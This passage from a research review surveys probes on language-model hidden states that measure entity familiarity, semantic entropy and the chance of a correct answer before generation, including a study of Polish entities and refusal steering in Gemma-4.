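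Invented star names may also look less real than invented people's names, in which case recognition itself would vary between relations. Taking into account another language model's ratings of how real each name looked made little difference to the result. But these ratings are only a proxy for recognition, since nobody measured the entity latents on these names. Asking for several different facts about the same invented person while recording the latents at the name would be a more direct test.

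Training and instructions also affect whether a model declines to answer or hallucinates. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B declined 34% of the questions, and the chat version declined 80%. All of these figures come from a prompt that asked for a single short phrase. When Lu and colleagues instead told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", hallucinations fell to zero or nearly zero in most models.

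## Is familiarity a matter of degree, and what does it track?

Ferrando and colleagues compared entities known to a model with unknown ones and discarded those in between, so their latents are weak evidence on whether familiarity comes in degrees. A model's training data may contain millions of sentences about Napoleon, a few dozen about a provincial mayor and none about an invented footballer. A signal that ranked all three would be more useful than one that only separated the footballer from the other two.

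### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

Earlier in 2024, Gottesman and Geva had treated a model's knowledge of an entity as a quantity. They took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about entities of varying fame, and used Wikidata to write an average of 5.3 questions about each, such as where a person was born. They aimed to predict the share of these questions that a model answered correctly. For example, Pythia 12B's share for George Washington was 0.67 over 12 questions.

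They took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each number to lie between 0 and 1, averaged the three vectors into one, and trained a probe on the result to predict the share of correct answers instead of a yes or no.

On held-out entities, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the rest must be noise in the measured accuracy, since five questions give only a rough measure of what a model knows about an entity.

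Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison exaggerates the probe's advantage because a few celebrities have enormous page counts, which distort an ordinary correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tested the logarithm of page views, and the probe still did better, but in one case only slightly. For predictions of how much of Vicuna 13B's biography of a person would be correct, the correlation was 0.65 for log page views and 0.66 for the probe.

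The score also rose when a model learned more about an entity. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single entity, and repeated this for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its score by 0.18, even though they had fitted the probe before the extra training. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens after narrow training, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other entities, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

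The model still seems to store the facts about those entities. When Gottesman and Geva copied the entity's hidden states from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last one, skipping the layers between, accuracy nearly returned to its earlier level. So the score measures what the model has stored about an entity more than it predicts what the model will answer.

The score may partly reflect the kind of entity. In another version of the probe, Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into the vocabulary words they most resemble and looked at which words affected the score most. Words that raised it included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", while those that lowered it were often suffixes, numbers and abbreviations. In Pythia 12B, example entities whose hidden states strongly resembled "Senator" had accuracies between 0.54 and 0.67, against an average of 0.35 for all entities. A probe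 could therefore make somewhat better predictions by detecting that a name belongs to a politician, even if the model had stored little about that politician.

### Traces of frequency in the training text

The obvious explanation for degrees of familiarity is that some names appear more often than others in a model's training text. Researchers need that text to check this, but few developers publish it.

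Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can reproduce a name from a single hidden state. They gave the model the hidden state from the name's last token, together with a trained vector that prompts it to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. Success on names depended mainly on how often the name occurs in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and less on how many tokens it has. A model thus seems to combine the tokens of a frequent name into a single hidden state but to leave those of a rare name separate.

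In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts instead of names. For each of about two dozen relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, they estimated a linear map from entity to answer, much like those of Lu and colleagues. They then used the map to edit an entity's hidden state to change the model's answer, for instance to say that Miles Davis played the guitar, and recorded how often this worked.

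In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, the success rate for a relation correlated at 0.82 with how often its entities and answers occurred together, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the entities alone. Editing worked almost perfectly once a relation's entities and answers had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B, regardless of when in training this happened. Merullo and colleagues also used measurements of the maps to predict how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training text, and were right to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

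Frequency therefore affects hidden states. But the success rate describes a whole relation, so it doesn't measure how familiar one name is to the model. The strongest link is also with the frequency of a pair, not of a single name.

Most studies have to use page views in place of frequency, and Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how good a substitute they are. They counted the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities from a larger sample. The rank correlation between these counts and Wikipedia page views averaged 0.76. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.)

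That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the correlation would be 0.75 even if page views only sorted the entities into a rare half and a frequent half, with a random order inside each. The actual correlation was 0.41 within the frequent half and only 0.10 within the rare half. Page views show roughly whether a name appeared often in a model's training data, but they are almost useless for ranking obscure names.

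Mozafari and colleagues also asked the models which of two entities is more popular, and built rankings from the answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's rankings correlated with the training counts at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among rare entities, better than page views in both cases. This suggests that the model holds some information about how often even rare names appeared in its training data, though the study did not examine hidden states.

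### Polish entities in ten bands of popularity

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Grzegorz Brzezinka looked for degrees of familiarity at the pre-answer position. Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), had separated famous Polish names from invented ones almost perfectly in even the smallest model, so it could not show finer differences.

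The new data set has 1,440 entities, split evenly among athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each domain, Brzezinka sorted 300 real entities into ten equal bands by page views on Polish Wikipedia over twelve months, and added 60 invented names. The invented names follow the rules of Polish word formation and have about as many tokens as the real ones. In every prompt, Brzezinka asks in Polish who or what the entity is and requests a one-sentence answer.

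Brzezinka trained each model's probe on the three most popular bands against the invented names, so the score estimates the probability that an entity is real. The training contained no information about how to order the other seven bands. If familiarity is graded, the scores of real entities should nevertheless rise with their page views. This is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over the four domains:

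| Model family | Models tested | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish | 4 (1.5B to 11B) | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, existing models trained further on Polish text | 3 (4B to 12B) | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 (4B and 12B) | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 (1.7B to 14B) | about 0 to 0.11 |

Among the Bielik models, the correlation rose with size, from 0.35 for the smallest to 0.57 for the largest. But Qwen3 14B scored hardly better than Qwen3 1.7B, so size alone was not enough to raise the correlation. Models from one family share much of their training, so the twelve models are closer to four independent cases.

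Comparing models before and after training on Polish text is more informative. PLLuM 12B was built from Mistral NeMo 12B, and PLLuM 8B from Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation rose from 0.102 to 0.277 in the first pair and from 0.193 to 0.359 in the second. Architecture, size and the tokenization of names stayed the same within each pair. Brzezinka attributes the rise to the Polish text alone. The tested PLLuM models had also gone through their developers' instruction training, which may have contributed, but training on more text about Polish people and places is the most likely cause.

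The accuracy of Bielik 11B, the best Polish model, followed the same gradient, rising from 0.06 in the least popular band of entities to 0.68 in the most popular. Brzezinka measured this by sampling five answers per entity and having another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge them. Popularity could produce both gradients even if familiarity and accuracy had no direct link, so Brzezinka tested whether familiarity still helped to predict errors after controlling for page views and domain. It did for Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and for Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001), although Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities tested.

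Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are a poor way to rank obscure names by actual exposure, so controlling for page views leaves much of that exposure unaccounted for. The remaining link with correctness could still come from how often the name appeared in each model's training data.

### Does the question's language or the name's spelling explain the signal?

A probe at the end of the prompt might respond to the wording of the question. To test this, Brzezinka kept the names and changed the rest of the prompt from Polish to English, using an older set of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented entities per domain. Probes trained in one language and applied to the other kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones. On entities not seen in training, probes on the four Bielik models still kept 98% to 100%, but probes on the two Gemma-4 models kept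 only 74% to 93%.

Asking the questions in English did not strengthen the signal in Gemma-4 either, which suggests that the difficulty is with Polish entities rather than Polish questions. However, the names were the same in both languages, so this test cannot rule out that invented names simply look odd.

Brzezinka therefore trained classifiers on the names' spelling alone. One that used short letter sequences separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes on the largest model of each family reached 0.859 to 0.934, so they detect something that the letter-sequence classifier misses.

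But the 0.786 comes from one simple classifier trained on a small set of names, so it is not an upper limit on what spelling can reveal. A language model was trained on far more names, and its hidden states could reflect that a surname is unusual in Poland even if the model has stored nothing about the person.

This worry is most serious for Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Their probes separate real from invented entities, at 0.871 and 0.859 in the largest models, yet give obscure real entities about the same scores as famous ones. We would expect that pattern if the probes responded mainly to whether a name looks real.

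For the Polish models, comparisons among real names provide better evidence. The correlations with page views exclude invented names, and they rose after Polish training although the names had not changed. In the earlier Bielik study, Brzezinka separated famous from obscure real athletes at 0.97 to 1.00. Obscure real athletes and invented ones, who should be about equally unfamiliar, still differed at 0.70 to 0.82. The models may have been slightly familiar with the obscure real athletes, but spelling probably explains much of this smaller difference. Spelling cannot easily explain the larger difference between famous and obscure athletes.

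### Familiarity and refusal in Gemma-4

Gemma-4 12B was the one model in the study that refused questions without any steering, so Brzezinka used it to test whether familiarity affects refusal. The experiment covered athletes only, 42 each of famous, obscure and invented ones. Brzezinka averaged the hidden states at layer 30 for the famous athletes, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and scaled the difference to length 1 to obtain a familiarity direction d. While the model ran, each hidden state h at that layer became

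h_new = h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and 3,840 is how many numbers it contains. A positive α pushes towards "familiar" and a negative one towards "unfamiliar".

At α = −24, the refusal rate for famous athletes rose from 0.24 to 1.00. At α = 8, the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. These pushes were about 39% and 13% of the hidden state's length, far less than the roughly 200% that Ferrando and colleagues used in their refusal experiments. But Brzezinka applied them at every token, including the tokens of the answer as the model wrote it.

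Random directions of equal length never caused a refusal. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random ones reduced the output to gibberish. So a push of that size doesn't by itself make the model refuse, but another meaningful direction might have had the same effect. The familiarity direction could also represent any of several differences between the famous athletes and the others: fame, how much the model knew about them and, for the invented athletes, whether they existed.

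The steering shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses it to do so. Che and Li found that these were separate matters for the latents in Gemma 2. Brzezinka raises the same reservation and suggests that intervening only on the prompt would be a better test.

Familiarity also didn't fully explain which questions Gemma-4 refused. A familiarity measure taken from the middle layers ranked refused names below answered ones with an AUROC of 0.955 among famous athletes, but it was only slightly better than chance among obscure and invented ones, at about 0.6. A probe on the late layers still predicted refusals in those two groups, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

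Brzezinka therefore computed a separate refusal direction at layer 44, from the difference between refused and answered questions about unfamiliar athletes. It had little in common with the familiarity direction, with a cosine of −0.14 between them. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing along it raised the rate by only 0.05 to 0.07 and had no effect on famous athletes. Gemma-4 thus appears to represent familiarity in its middle layers and something closer to a decision about refusing in later ones, with other influences entering in between.

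One such influence is the kind of entity. On a sample from the ten-band data set, Gemma-4 refused between 52% and 64% of questions about real people, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka reads this as a policy of caution about biographies.

The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented entities, and never refused. Their hidden states separated real from invented names about as well as Gemma-4's or better, and in Bielik and PLLuM they also tracked popularity much more closely. A usable signal therefore doesn't lead to refusals unless training has connected the two.

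### Familiarity compared with semantic entropy

The same study compared the familiarity probe with semantic entropy, calculated from five sampled answers. There were two tasks: to tell invented from real entities, and to tell real entities about which the model was mostly wrong from those about which it was mostly right. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | Real or invented: probe | Real or invented: semantic entropy | Right or wrong: probe | Right or wrong: semantic entropy |
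|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

The probe was clearly better at detecting invented entities, which is not surprising, since Brzezinka trained it to do that. Semantic entropy did no better than guessing in two of the models. In Qwen3, which got almost everything wrong, answers about obscure real people probably varied about as much as answers about people who do not exist.

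Semantic entropy was the steadier predictor of wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.81 in all four models. It measures whether a model's answers agree, which is more directly connected to whether they are right. The differences on this task are uncertain, though, because the probe's AUROC of 0.914 for Qwen3 depends on the only seven entities that model was mostly right about, and PLLuM was mostly right about only 25.

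The 0.409 for Gemma-4 comes from the labels and doesn't show that familiar entities led to more errors than unfamiliar ones. The judge had to mark every answer correct or incorrect, and it marked refusals correct more often than not. Since Gemma-4 refused mainly when a name was unfamiliar, many unfamiliar entities counted as successes, and the probe appeared to predict errors backwards. The same labels probably made semantic entropy look like a better predictor, because it is zero when a model refuses every time.

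Counting refusals as correct also made the model look more accurate than it was. Its error rate was 60% by that count, but 90% among the 149 entities for which it gave an answer. It was mostly right about only 13 of them, too few to show whether familiarity predicts its errors. A fair test would need separate labels for refusals, right answers and wrong answers.

### A score for an entity is not confidence in a fact

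Even a finely graded familiarity score gives only one number per entity, though a model may know some facts about that entity and not others. In Gottesman and Geva's example, their probe might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but that does not show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. A model that was certain of half the facts and ignorant of the rest and a model that was about half sure of each fact could both score 55%.

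A model is likely to answer some questions about an entity much better than others, because what it learns depends on which things its training text mentions together. For example, a person can be very familiar to a model through one achievement, even though the text rarely mentions their father's name alongside theirs. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each entity. These models answered 7.4% of the PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose entity and answer often appeared together.

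A familiar name can also be the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and grouped the results by how popular the chosen option was. Average confidence (the probability of the chosen option) stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for little-known choices to 0.03 for the most popular. The benchmark exaggerates this fall because some versions of each question make every wrong option more popular than the right one. Even so, confidence would have fallen along with accuracy if it tracked whether the answer was correct.

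The Polish study cannot separate familiarity from confidence in this sense, because it uses only one question per entity. A high Bielik score for a writer may mean that the model recognises the name or that it is confident in the one-sentence description it is about to give. Both would produce the same ordering of writers in this design.

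## What do probes for semantic entropy pick up before the answer?

In the Polish study, Brzezinka had to sample answers to obtain semantic entropy. Once trained, a semantic entropy probe can estimate it without sampling. Kossen and colleagues introduced these probes in 2024 and suggested that a system could use them at the pre-answer position to decline a question before generating anything. But much of their evidence about what the probes detect comes from the end of the answer, so the results for the two positions need to be read separately.

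### Training a probe on agreement between answers

For each question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one answer by always taking the most probable next token. They stored the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of this answer. They then sampled ten more answers and computed semantic entropy from them. For short answers, DeBERTa, a small language model, classified whether two answers implied each other.

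Semantic entropy is a number, but they wanted a yes-or-no label, partly so that they could compare their probes with probes for right and wrong answers. They therefore looked for the threshold γ that best splits the questions into a low group and a high group:

γ* = argmin over γ of [ Σ_low (SE_j − m_low)² + Σ_high (SE_j − m_high)² ]

Here SE_j is the semantic entropy of question j, and m_low and m_high are the average entropies of the two groups. The best threshold makes the entropies in each group as close as possible to that group's average.

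Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.0. A threshold between 0.6 and 1.8 gives group averages of 0.3 and 1.9, and the squared distances from those averages add up to 0.20. Splitting the questions into equal halves would put 0.6 in the high group and raise the total to 1.21. The first split has the smaller total, so the first four questions get the label "low" and the last two get "high". This treats an entropy of 0.6, where about seven answers in ten agree, the same as complete agreement. But the choice of threshold seems to matter little, since equal halves worked almost as well when the researchers tried them.

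The last step is an ordinary logistic regression that predicts the label from a hidden state. The researchers used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for longer ones. No step requires the correct answers, so the method can use questions without an answer key.

### Before the answer and at its end

All ten sampled answers start from the same prompt, so they share one pre-answer hidden state, and a probe on that state can only make one forecast for the whole question. The hidden state at the end of an answer also depends on what the model wrote. A probe on that state might detect that the answer is unusual, or simply that it is "yes".

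The prompt determines the model's distribution of answers, and therefore its semantic entropy, so information about the entropy must exist somewhere in the prompt's hidden states. Kossen and colleagues tested whether a single hidden state holds enough of this information in a form that a linear probe can use.

The tests covered short answers from Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on four sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google). At the end of the answer, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes on later layers did better. At the pre-answer position, the AUROCs were slightly lower but still good. The probes also worked at both positions when Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B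 answered in a full sentence.

For short answers, a probe on a late layer could predict semantic entropy before the answer begins just by detecting how widely the probability is spread across possible next tokens. The model's last layers prepare these probabilities, and the first token of a short answer often determines which answer the model gives. If the probability is spread over "Vienna", "Graz" and "Linz", the sampled answers will differ too.

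That can't easily explain the results for full sentences, where the first token may only repeat part of the question. In those tests, the middle layers more often gave the best results. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the final layers are mainly used to predict the next token, which in a sentence often depends more on grammar than on the fact requested.

### Comparison with probes trained on correctness

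The AUROCs above measure how well a probe predicts semantic entropy. Users mostly care about wrong answers, and the natural alternative for predicting those is a correctness probe, which is trained on whether the model's answer was right. Kossen and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe in six settings, four with short answers and two with full-sentence answers.

When the training and test questions came from the same set, the two probes were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe. The researchers also trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on the others. In that test, the semantic entropy probe was ahead in all six settings, by 0.022 to 0.105. Its lead was largest for the small models Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and smallest for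 Llama 2 70B when it answered in sentences.

These comparisons used the end of the answer, so they are not evidence for the pre-answer probe. Each probe's input also joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers instead of using a single layer. For the pre-answer position, Kossen and colleagues report only tests on familiar sets of questions, where both kinds of probe detected wrong answers about as well as at the end of the answer.

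Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage on unfamiliar questions. One is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy marking. They support this with the finding that probes predicted entropy with a clearly higher AUROC than they predicted correctness. But the same gap could appear if entropy were easier to guess from superficial properties of the question.

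Their other explanation is that a correctness probe learns features of its training set, such as a subject in which the model tends to do badly, and these features are of little use elsewhere. They conjecture that a semantic entropy probe may instead capture uncertainty that arises because the model failed to gather relevant facts for the question. This would fit Geva and colleagues' account of recall. Kossen and colleagues left testing the conjecture to future work.

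### The yes-no shortcut

The high BioASQ scores for Llama 2 7B show how a probe can predict entropy without detecting any such failure. Kossen and colleagues attribute these scores, which were high at both positions, to yes-no questions. The other three sets have few of them. A yes-no question has such limited entropy that it will usually be labelled "low".

A hypothetical example shows how well a probe can score by detecting only whether a question is open. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are yes-no questions and all have low entropy. The model knows little biomedicine, so 60 of the 70 open questions have high entropy and 10 have low entropy. The probe ranks a high-entropy question above a low-entropy one in three quarters of such pairs and ties in the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.875 if each tie counts as half. If the model knew more and only 30 of the open questions had high entropy, the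 same probe would score 0.71. Kossen and colleagues likewise connect the shortcut with Llama 2 7B's low accuracy.

They describe this explanation as likely but do not report scores with the yes-no questions removed. The shortcut may also have helped the semantic entropy probes on unfamiliar questions, where their advantage over correctness probes was particularly large on BioASQ. Yes-no questions are easier to get right by luck, so a probe that recognises questions with few possible answers would also predict some of the model's correct answers.

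### Adding a passage that contains the answer

To check that their probes did not rely on such correlations, Kossen and colleagues varied how hard the questions were without changing their wording. TriviaQA comes with supporting passages that make the answers easy to find. They normally left these out, but in this experiment they ran Llama 2 7B both with and without the passage in front of the question.

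With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. An entropy of 1.84 corresponds to about six equally common answers, and 0.50 to fewer than two. The probe was trained only on prompts without a passage, but its estimated probability of high entropy also dropped with the passage, from values mostly around 0.9.

A probe that responded only to the question's wording or topic would have made the same prediction with or without the passage, so the change is good evidence that the probe detects something more. It is weaker evidence against the probe detecting entity familiarity, because a passage about an entity also gives the model facts about it. The passage also changes the prompt's length and format. A control with an irrelevant passage of the same length would have shown whether those changes alone lower the score, but the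 researchers report none.

The experiment applied the probe at the end of the answer, after the model had found the answer in the passage and written it down. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe applied before the answer would have predicted the improvement.

The starting accuracy of 26% is also oddly low. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama 2 7B answers 64.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, and Kossen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their usual prompt for short answers begins with five worked examples, but the prompt they show for this experiment has none. If the model had no examples to follow, some of its low accuracy and high entropy may have come from a poor prompt rather than a lack of knowledge.

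### Pre-answer probes on newer models

Two Oxford studies later tested the probes at the pre-answer position on newer models. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Ministral and SmolLM3 families. The training data were 4,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, filtered to those that make sense without answer options. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used four models and 1,000 questions from each of three sets, including one of medical exam questions.

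Both studies measured how well the probes detect wrong answers, and both included a correctness probe at the same position. For comparison, they also computed semantic entropy itself by sampling. These are the average AUROCs:

| Questions | Models | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.804 |
| MMLU | 7 | 0.628 | 0.679 | 0.663 |
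| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

In models released after Kossen and colleagues wrote, a single hidden state from before the answer still predicts errors on trivia well above chance. It is much less useful on exam questions. Many MMLU questions require reasoning, and a model may not settle on an answer to these until it has worked through some of the steps.

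The correctness probe did better in four of the five rows, by 1 to 6 points, and the two probes were level on BioASQ. Yes-no questions might explain the tie, but the study does not separate them. For questions like those in its training set, a semantic entropy probe is therefore mainly worth choosing when nobody has correct answers to train on.

The averages combine very different scores from individual models. On BioASQ, the semantic entropy probe scored 0.798 for Ministral 8B but 0.622 for Qwen3 4B. On the medical exam questions, Ministral 8B had the lowest score of the four, 0.539, which is hardly better than guessing. With 150 test questions per model, such scores are uncertain by about 0.04 to 0.06, too little to explain the 0.18 gap on BioASQ. All the models in both studies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

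The four-model study also tested whether a system could use these scores to keep its error rate below a chosen limit. Phillips and colleagues used one group of questions to set the score above which the system declines to answer, then measured the error rate among its answers to new questions. For limits between 5% and 30%, the semantic entropy probe missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 19 on BioASQ, and the correctness probe missed by 6 and 22. A system using a probe with an AUROC above 0.7 may therefore still fail to keep its error rate below the limit, whichever label the probe was trained on.

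### Errors that the training label cannot show

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and a probe trained to predict that entropy learns to rate the question as low risk. When Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a large share of the questions had an entropy of exactly zero, including many that the model got wrong. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores, and it often gave the wrong answers higher risk scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.844 for sampled semantic entropy.

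The problem is worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, against 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Average entropy was close to zero for both right answers (0.060) and wrong ones (0.115). A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would do no better than 0.58.

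However, an imperfect probe can occasionally do better than the label it was trained on. If ten sampled answers all agree, the entropy is zero, even if the model would give a different answer once in fifteen tries. The probe may still score that question as riskier than one the model always answers the same way. This doesn't help when the model repeats the same misconception every time.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, also sampled ten answers per question, but they trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong rather than the semantic entropy. If the correct answer is Vienna and all ten answers are Graz, the semantic entropy is 0 but the error share is 1. Unlike semantic entropy, the error share can't be calculated without the correct answers.

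They also changed where the probe looks. Instead of using only the last token, their attention probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all n prompt tokens in one layer:

ĥ = Σ α_j h_j, with α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ exp(q·h_k)

The vector q is learned during training. The probe gives more weight to tokens whose hidden states align with q, so it can focus on a name or on the phrase that specifies the requested fact.

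Across five models, this probe detected wrong answers before generation with an average AUROC of 0.78 on SQuAD, 0.73 on Natural Questions (the larger dataset NQ Open is drawn from) and 0.65 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The same kind of probe on the finished answer reached 0.82, 0.73 and 0.72. Most of the improvement over a simple linear probe came from the weighted average, and the new label added 2 to 3 points. But the linear probe averaged over all prompt tokens in the last layer, which is probably a poor choice. The study also did not include a semantic entropy probe, so it doesn't show how much better an error share is as a label than semantic entropy.

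Miftakhova and Zaytsev gave the models a passage with every question and told them to use it. A model's stored knowledge about an entity should matter less there than in TriviaQA, yet the pre-answer probes still worked. So some pre-answer signals predict errors in reading as well as recall, at least when the probe can draw on the whole prompt.

### Predicting the answers instead of their spread

A semantic entropy probe reduces everything that the hidden state might indicate about the coming answer to one number. In the seven-model study, Phillips, Wu and colleagues tried to recover more. They used a separate language model to turn each sampled answer into a vector z, such that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors. They then trained a small network to predict, from the hidden state h at the last prompt token, how the vectors of 32 sampled answers are distributed:

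q(z | h) = Σ π_k(h) N(z; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h))

This is a weighted sum of bell curves, where curve k has centre μ_k, width σ_k and weight π_k, all of which depend on the hidden state. The network should predict a single narrow peak when the model nearly always gives one answer, and several peaks or a wide one when its answers vary.

The spread of the predicted distribution detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU, slightly below the semantic entropy probe on both. But unlike that probe, the network can also score a particular answer by the value of q at that answer's vector.

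Phillips and colleagues used these scores for two tests on TriviaQA. The first test measured how well the scores distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to some other question. The AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.989 in all seven models, so the pre-answer hidden state clearly indicates what sort of answer is coming. This test is fairly easy, since a date is an implausible answer to a question about a painter. The second test measured how well the scores separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.557 to 0.616.

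A third test used each MMLU question's four answer options. The highest-scoring option was correct in 29% to 36% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The models themselves answered 36% to 55% of the questions correctly without seeing the options. The predicted distribution therefore lacked some of the information the models had, either because the hidden state did not contain it yet or because the small network failed to extract it. For Qwen3 4B, the predicted spread sometimes had almost no correlation with the actual spread of the sampled answers. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign that the necessary information was not accessible from the one hidden state they used.

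### Use on code and during generation

Attempts to act on the probes' predictions have been less successful. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained semantic entropy probes on three small models that write code, grouping sampled programs by what they do when run. The probe scores correlated with correctness at only −0.20 to −0.48, about as weakly as simpler measures that need no training. When the end-of-answer probe's score indicated high uncertainty, the system discarded the program and sampled another. This lowered the share of correct programs on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, by 3 to 10 percentage points in all three models.

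They also used a pre-answer probe to decide when to switch to a more careful way of choosing tokens. This helped one model on HumanEval and made the other two worse. But the reported changes are all multiples of about 3.2 points, as a test set of 31 tasks would produce, so each gain or loss amounts to one to three programs. The regeneration method also replaced the model's most probable program with a random sample, which is often worse, so the poor results may be due as much to that method as to the probe.

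Other researchers have built semantic entropy probes into systems that run while the model is writing. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) applies them to answers based on retrieved documents. Its detector runs a probe on the hidden state before and after each feed-forward network in the deeper layers, and treats a large change in the predicted entropy as a sign that the model is relying on stored knowledge instead of the documents. Wang reports 3% to 10% higher accuracy than an earlier detector without the probes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) speeds up text generation by using hidden states to estimate how probable a meaning is, rather than how much meanings vary.

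There is still little evidence on how well pre-answer predictions carry over to new kinds of question. When Phillips and colleagues trained the networks that predict a whole distribution on TriviaQA and tested them on MMLU, or the other way round, AUROC fell by only 4 to 5 points on average. On MMLU it had little room to fall, since it was only 0.623 even when the networks were trained on MMLU itself. None of these later studies trains a semantic entropy probe and a correctness probe at the pre-answer position and compares them on unfamiliar questions, although better performance on such questions was the main reason Kossen and colleagues gave for preferring entropy as a label.

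## How much can be predicted from the question alone?

Some questions are hard for almost any model. A probe that recognises them can predict many of a model's errors without detecting anything about what that model has learned. To measure this effect, researchers have tried to predict a model's errors from the question without using the model's hidden states.

### P(IK), a trained estimate that the model knows the answer

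In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They defined it as the chance that a sampled answer will be correct. Each question gets a single P(IK), which doesn't refer to any proposed answer.

The training data for P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, came from 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". A small extra output at the last token of the question learned to predict these labels. Training also changed the rest of the model, so P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about its answers, while an ordinary probe shows only what is already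 available in the hidden states.

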